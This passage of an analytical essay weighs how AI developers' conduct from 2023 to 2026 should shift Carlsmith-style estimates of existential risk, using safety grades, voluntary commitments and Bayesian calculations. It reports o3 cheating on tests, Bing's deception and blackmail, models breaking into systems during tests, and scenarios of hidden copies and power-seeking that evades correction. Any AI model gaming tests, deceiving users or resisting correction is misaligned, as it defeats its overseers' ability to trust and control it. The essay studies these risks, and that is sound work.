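In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The agreement creates no new legal requirements.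 Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Wang and colleagues had concluded from the 2023 commitments that future ones should be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and allow the public to check the results. The accord improves on the first two counts, since it sets dates for particular actions and its signatories are mostly builders of advanced models. On the third, it provides for auditors, which the 2023 commitments did not. Their usefulness will depend on who chooses them, what standards they apply and whether they publish what they find. An auditor who checks a company's controls against the company's own minimum standards can establish whether the company met those standards, but not whether they were adequate.

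### Did the least careful developers pull the others down?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The grades are based on evidence from before June 2026, so they don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the accord. "Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for keeping control of very powerful systems.

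| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

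Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its graders share its worries. The graders also relied heavily on what companies publish. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The institute notes that Chinese companies answer to binding national rules, which may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary promises. The exact grades therefore matter less than the differences between companies, some of which are hard to dispute. Anthropic has a detailed framework, a named officer responsible for it and a commitment to outside reviews. DeepSeek has no framework. xAI has one, but the graders found no procedure linking its thresholds to its release decisions.

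The grades did not converge towards the bottom between the two editions, as they should have if careless developers were dragging down careful ones. The gap between the top and the bottom grew. OpenAI's grade fell, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the 2.3 of a C+. The grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai also fell, Meta's rose, and the rest stayed the same.

The leading developers also did not copy xAI after it released Grok 4 without documentation. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 the following month, and xAI published its missing card within weeks. In the first years of the frameworks, some developers also followed others towards stricter practices. After Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and several companies later built filters against biological weapons like those Anthropic had used. These cases fit Carlsmith's suggestion that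 an industry may settle on a minimum standard, but they mostly involve measures that were easy to adopt or safeguards against misuse.

The evidence that competition weakened safety rules is stronger for rules that might one day require a company to stop. The institute's graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled earlier pledges to pause, and one grader thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the loosening began before that retreat, when Anthropic added clauses about rivals in October 2024 and OpenAI did so in April 2025. Neither company named the competitor it was worried about, and the companies most likely to overtake either of them were the other leaders, which had frameworks of their own. The pressure seems to have come more from the leaders' expectations of each other than from a reckless outsider.

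Carlsmith expected less cautious developers to use risky systems first and put pressure on the rest to follow. In the revisions of 2024 to 2026, companies changed their safety rules in advance, in case a rival behaved badly. Competition may not be the whole explanation. A company might also abandon a promise to pause because it no longer wants to be bound by it, and use a careless rival as an excuse. Anthropic had other reasons too, including the ambiguity of its tests. But two companies wrote competitors' behaviour into their safety rules, so it is hard to argue that competition had no effect.

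By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreeing to stop together on terms everyone can verify. None of the companies has said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it, and none has offered to stop first.

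## How much should the 2023–2025 record change the estimates?

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of existential catastrophe, 5.1%, is the product of six probabilities. Premise 4 is that trillion-dollar failures would follow from premises 1 to 3. Even if developers' conduct had made Carlsmith certain of it, his estimate would have risen only to about 7.9%, the product of the other five probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.95).

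Other forecasters had more room to move, or much less. The table takes each forecaster's own figures and changes only premise 4.

| Forecaster | Own score on premise 4 | Product of all six premises | Product with premise 4 at 65% | Product with premise 4 at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 2.3% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| Superforecasters, final medians | 25% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
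| Kokotajlo | 90% | 43.6% | 31.5% | 48.4% |

Developers' conduct matters most for Anonymous 1's estimate. That engineer gave a 90% chance to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to alignment being much harder, and 90% to permanent disempowerment once the damage had passed a trillion dollars. The total was low mainly because the engineer was confident that people would prevent such damage, and gave it only a 10% chance (premise 4). Raising that to 65% increases the total from about 2% to 15%.

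The same change multiplies the product of the superforecasters' medians by 2.6, but that only raises it from 0.2% to 0.5%. They gave premise 5 a probability of 5% and premise 6 a probability of 40%, which together divide the product of the other premises by 50. Even a superforecaster who lost all trust in AI companies could still have a product below 1%.

The most worried forecasters also have little room to raise their estimates. Soares's three-premise estimate would rise only from 77% to 81% if he became certain of the last step, which covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities could fall a long way if developers proved trustworthy, but even with premise 4 at 65% it would be about six times Carlsmith's.

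### How strong is the evidence?

Developers' conduct is evidence only to the extent that it was more likely under one view of developers than under another. The first view is that they will deploy misaligned APS systems if alignment turns out to be hard, and the second is that they will heed the warnings and hold those systems back. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the odds on the first view by the ratio of the conduct's likelihood under that view to its likelihood under the other.

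Carlsmith did not split his 65% into a deployment step and a harm step, so any starting point is illustrative. For example, 75% for deployment (odds of 3 to 1) and 87% for harm multiply to about 65%. The probabilities in the next table are also illustrative.

| Event | Probability if developers will press on | Probability if developers will heed warnings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o3 with a known fault | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
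| Anthropic retrains Claude Opus 4 after a warning | 50% | 70% | 0.7 |
| Companies add clauses about rivals to their safety rules | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| All three | 30% | 16.8% | 1.8 |

The odds become 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Premise 4 then rises from 65% to 0.84 × 0.87, or 73%, and Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 5.8%.

The combined ratio is small because a careful company could have done much of what a careless one did. OpenAI disclosed o3's cheating, and both outside evaluators thought a catastrophe unlikely, so a company that would hold back a truly dangerous system might well have released o3 too. The table therefore gives the release a 40% chance on the second view rather than, say, 5%. Anthropic's retraining of Opus 4 is also weak evidence, because retraining an unfinished model is little more of a burden for a careless company than for a careful one.

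A reader who thought the release of o3 was five times as likely on the first view, rather than twice as likely, would get a combined ratio of about 4.5 and a total of 6.4%. A combined ratio of 10 would give 6.6%. With the harm step at 87%, the total cannot exceed 6.9%, however strong the evidence about deployment, because that evidence doesn't change the harm step.

The size of the update also depends on how much of Carlsmith's doubt was about deployment rather than harm. If he had been 95% sure of deployment and 68% sure of the harm, a ratio of 1.8 would raise his total only to 5.3%. If all his doubt had been about deployment, the total would reach 6.1%.

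Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three events are independent given a forecaster's view of developers, which is not quite true. OpenAI released o3 and added its clause about rivals in the same month, and commercial pressure may explain both. Leaving out the clauses about rivals lowers the combined ratio to 1.4 and the total to 5.6%.

These ratios are too small to move Anonymous 1 to 65%. If the engineer's 10% meant a 20% chance of deployment and a 50% chance of harm, a ratio of 1.8 raises the deployment step to 31% and the total from 2.3% to 3.5%. If it meant 80% and 12.5%, the total rises only to 2.5%. Getting to 65% would take evidence about 17 times likelier on the first view, and the engineer would also have to have thought that harm was certain to follow deployment. The jump from 2% to 15% is therefore the most that a complete change of mind about developers could plausibly produce,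 and the public record does not justify one.

### Evidence a forecaster already expected

A forecaster who expected the developers' conduct should change their estimate less than one who did not. Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (May 2023) gives an example about GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. If GPT-6 is scary smart, as they expected, the estimate rises only to 50%. If it isn't, the estimate falls to 10%.

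Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that some developers would knowingly release misaligned systems, so his 65% estimate already allowed for something like the release of o3. If every company had instead cancelled its models at the first sign of deception, he would have had to cut that estimate sharply.

According to the same essay, a forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that an estimate will later rise to x times its current value. If a forecaster at 2% thought there was a 60% chance of later being at 4%, that possibility alone would bring the expected future estimate to at least 2.4%, so the current estimate should be at least that high.

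For Anonymous 1, whose total would grow 6.5 times, the limit is about 15%. An engineer who now makes that jump either saw something that would have looked improbable in 2021 or started with the wrong number. In the second case, Carlsmith advises dropping the old estimate without trying to justify it. He applies the rule with some caution, because people do not have complete probability distributions in their heads, and a forecaster who gives a very small number on the spot may not have thought about what would change it.

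### What premise 4 leaves out

Changing only premise 4 leaves out the effect of developers' conduct on premise 3, where Carlsmith includes part of the willingness to deploy in explaining his 40% estimate. He writes that misaligned systems could be attractive to deploy because decision-makers overestimate their ability to control a very profitable system, or because competition and differences in caution make some of them willing to deploy a system they know is misaligned.

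OpenAI released o3, a model that cheated, and the market accepted it. This makes premise 3 somewhat more likely, because it is easier to build a misaligned system that somebody wants to deploy when customers and executives mind its faults less. Carlsmith had expected lawsuits, regulation and public backlash to make systems of uncertain alignment less attractive, but for faults like o3's, these pressures were not strong enough to stop the release.

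The record also contains some reassuring evidence about how hard alignment is. If repairs are usually as simple as restoring Opus 4's missing training data, the estimate for premise 3 should fall. But OpenAI's trouble with reward hacking, which lasted more than a year after o3, is evidence that repairs are usually harder than that.

A repair that passes its tests may still fail. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Ofria then randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some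 of them still passed. Selection alone produced the behaviour that defeated both versions of the test, since the organisms had no plans and no idea of a tester.

The record also bears on premise 5, which depends on how well people correct failures. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within days and paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, which are small examples of successful correction. But Carlsmith also described systems that behave well for a long time after release because seizing power is not yet worth the risk of detection, and cases in which people are unwilling to make the sacrifices a correction requires. In his extreme example, a system has so many hidden copies that removing it would mean shutting down the internet. Anthropic's decision to drop its general commitment to pause is weak evidence that companies will refuse to make much smaller sacrifices.

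Modest changes to several premises can matter more than a large change to one. As an illustration, raise premise 3 from 40% to 50%, premise 4 to 73% and premise 5 from 40% to 45%. Carlsmith's total becomes

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 8.1%

which is higher than he could have reached by setting premise 4 alone to 100%. The opposite is just as easy to produce. If the successful repairs persuaded him to lower premise 3 from 40% to 35%, while premise 4 still rose to 73%, the total would go back to 5.1%.

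A forecaster who updates several premises must avoid counting the same evidence twice. Premise 4 assumes that premise 3 is true, and premise 3 already includes systems that are attractive partly because developers tolerate their faults. Anyone who raises premise 3 because companies proved tolerant should therefore raise premise 4, the deployment step, by less than the 1.8 calculation implies. If all three increases rest on the release of o3, the 8.1% is too high.

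AI progress has probably raised the total more than developers' conduct has. Raising premises 1 and 2 from 65% and 80% to 95% each, again as an illustration, takes Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 8.9% with no change in his opinion of developers. Including the increase in premise 4 to 73% brings the total to 10%. A forecaster whose overall estimate has doubled since 2021 has therefore not necessarily lost trust in companies.

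### Objections to using the record

The systems of 2023–2025 may have been too weak for their release to show much about how developers would treat stronger ones. A company that releases a coding assistant that cheats might still withhold a system that could take over a power grid. This objection lowers the ratio but leaves the evidence some value. Suppose there is an even chance that conduct with weak systems has no connection with conduct with strong ones. If there is no connection, the record is equally likely on either view of developers, say 23.4%, which is halfway between the 30% and 16.8% in the earlier table. Averaging 23.4% with each of those figures gives 26.7% and 20.1%, a ratio of 1.3. The deployment step then rises from 75% to 80% instead of 84%, and Carlsmith's total rises to 5.5%.

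Developers may also have looked better in 2023–2025 than they will later because their systems were still weak. Carlsmith expects stronger systems to make fewer revealing mistakes, so companies probably had clearer warnings in these years than they will get from APS systems. OpenAI released o3 after plain evidence that it cheated, so it is unlikely to hold back a later model on suspicion alone.

The safeguards companies relied on may also stop working as models become more capable. Carlsmith compares an imperfectly aligned system to Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Employing Bob is safe because his employer pays him for the work, he has no access to the company's bank account, and the law discourages theft. If he becomes a much better hacker, he may be able to get into the account without his employer knowing. It was sensible for Anthropic to rely on its own security when releasing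 a model of Opus 4's ability in May 2025, but by the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

A company's tolerance of small harms may also be a poor guide to its tolerance of large ones. Engineers made planes, bridges and rockets safe partly by learning from failures, each of which did limited harm. By this reasoning, releasing a flattering chatbot and withdrawing it within days is how an industry learns. Carlsmith only partly accepts the comparison. He thinks a system that can copy itself and resist correction is more like an engineered virus, which nobody could make safe by learning from escapes, so developers would have to adopt a much stricter standard before they needed it.

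The people who run the world's most dangerous facilities knew the stakes from the start, so they are a better guide than chatbot companies to how AI developers would behave when they know the stakes. Carlsmith found the record of nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons sites and the laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens "very far from comforting". But these facilities have not caused a global catastrophe, so the comparison supports some doubt about developers, but not a figure as high as 95% for the deployment step.

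The lack of disasters so far is also poor evidence that the harm step has a low probability. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* illustrates this with military aid to Ukraine. On one theory, each new kind of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance that Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and on a rival theory the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new kinds of weapon sent without a launch should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability. It would take about 34 deliveries without a launch to halve the odds on that theory.

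The same holds for AI releases that a few critics called reckless and that ended without serious harm. A forecaster should lower the estimate for the harm step slightly after each one, and by even less if the model lacked the ability to cause a disaster, as was true of nearly all of them in 2023–2025. The objection about small harms therefore also applies to optimists, who can't treat a run of harmless releases as proof that large releases will be harmless.

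Carlsmith's horizon is 2070, and the companies, laws and incentives of 2025 will not last that long. California, the European Union and the White House have all adopted new rules or commitments since the first safety frameworks, and stronger ones may follow. In March 2026 Carlsmith argued that AI companies should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral third party should certify it before they go ahead. He called this "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do". He was pessimistic about regulation within a country, though less so than about international agreements. But he thought that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that governments would have some leverage because advanced computing depends on a small number of suppliers.

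Changes before 2070 may not all favour caution. Companies' own rules became looser between 2024 and 2026 even as laws became stricter. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", when a company that is ahead slows down to work on safety, and dropping out of the race, when it slows down even though it will fall behind. In its current policy, Anthropic promises something like burning a lead in some circumstances but does not promise to drop out. Carlsmith also says that expectations can be self-fulfilling, so a widely believed forecast of reckless conduct could help to produce it.

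So future change is mainly a reason to give the record less weight, and how much less depends on when a forecaster expects APS systems. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. On that timeline, the companies making the decisions will be nearly the same as in 2023–2025, so the record should count almost in full. Garfinkel thought it only 30% likely that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, so he could reasonably treat the conduct of a young industry as weak evidence about the distant future.

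### How the forecasters moved

Carlsmith's largest revision came before the conduct in question. By May 2022 he had added a note to his report that put the risk above 10%, nine months before Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public. He explained the change a year later in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. His 5% included a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, so it implied that if they did arrive, humanity had about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than that. (The remaining 8% matches the ceiling of 7.9% only because premises 1 and 4 both happened to score 65%.)

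By his own rule, Carlsmith should have given less than a 50% chance to his estimate ever doubling. He wrote that he might have seen enough worrying evidence in the meantime to justify the change, or that he might have been "just wrong" before.

The essay mentions that Google had declared a "Code Red" over AI and that Microsoft's chief executive had announced that a race was starting. Bing had shown "deception and manipulation and blackmail", though Carlsmith did not think it was the kind that worried him most. He noticed that these events had made him more worried at a gut level, even though people who worried about AI had predicted much of this for years. He chose not to work out how much these events should change his views. He also noted that public sympathy for concerns about AI had pleasantly surprised some pessimists.

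Carlsmith's estimate was still in double digits when he moved to Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote then that he had become more pessimistic while working out in detail the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligence. The plan was to get lucky, or else to have AI systems short of superintelligence do the scientific work quickly, under commercial and geopolitical pressure and without being able to learn about the most serious failures by trial and error. This is mostly a reason to raise the probability of premise 3.

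Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, thought the company's changes to its safety policy might well have been reasonable, but that they showed the limits of voluntary rules, especially as competition grows. He thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would. He was also wary of any case for the company that relied on it taking steps that would cripple its business. He did not connect these doubts about its behavior under pressure to his estimate.

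Most of the other scores are too old to reflect the record. Soares, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner gave theirs in 2021 and Lifland in 2022, and Shah's small revision only corrected his own scoring. Levinstein's review came out after the Bing episode, but his main objections were not about developers' conduct. By their last round, the superforecasters had seen ChatGPT and Bing but not o3 or the loosening of the safety frameworks, so their 25% on premise 4 does not indicate what they would think of either.

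Almost no finding about developers would remove Thorstad's doubts. In 2021 he put premise 3 at 0.1%, and even if premise 4 were raised to 100%, the product of his premises would be less than one in a million. By 2023 he considered his overall estimate of 0.00002% too high, and doubted that estimating AI risk made good methodological sense.

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad asks for a reason to expect catastrophic kinds of misalignment, such as "catastrophic underweighting" and "rapid swamping". In the first, a system gives far too little weight to how bad it would be for people to lose control. In the second, it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs human disempowerment. To show how far current models are from this, he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would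 infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That test measures whether a model understands what people want, and o3's behaviour suggests that this understanding isn't enough to ensure good conduct. It produced a plan for the graphics-chip task that it recognised went against the user's intention. Cheating on a programming test is very far from disempowering humanity, so Thorstad can keep his main conclusion, but he now needs further argument to infer good conduct from good answers.

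A study by the Forecasting Research Institute helps explain why forecasters change their estimates so little. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated in writing and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates the most. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

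The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments. Resolving one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the median pair's gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points.

The two groups disagreed partly about how well society would respond to dangers from AI, which is close to the disagreement over premise 4. But the sceptics' most important questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI systems, while the concerned group's were mostly about progress in alignment. To these sceptics, a company's decision to release o3 would matter less than what a future model could do.

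One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their minds. The concerned group would have been reassured by years of progress without such demonstrations. In spring 2026, METR concluded that a small rogue deployment was plausible inside AI companies. This finding does not quite match the crux, but it is much closer than anything the participants had seen when they gave their estimates of 0.12% and 20%.
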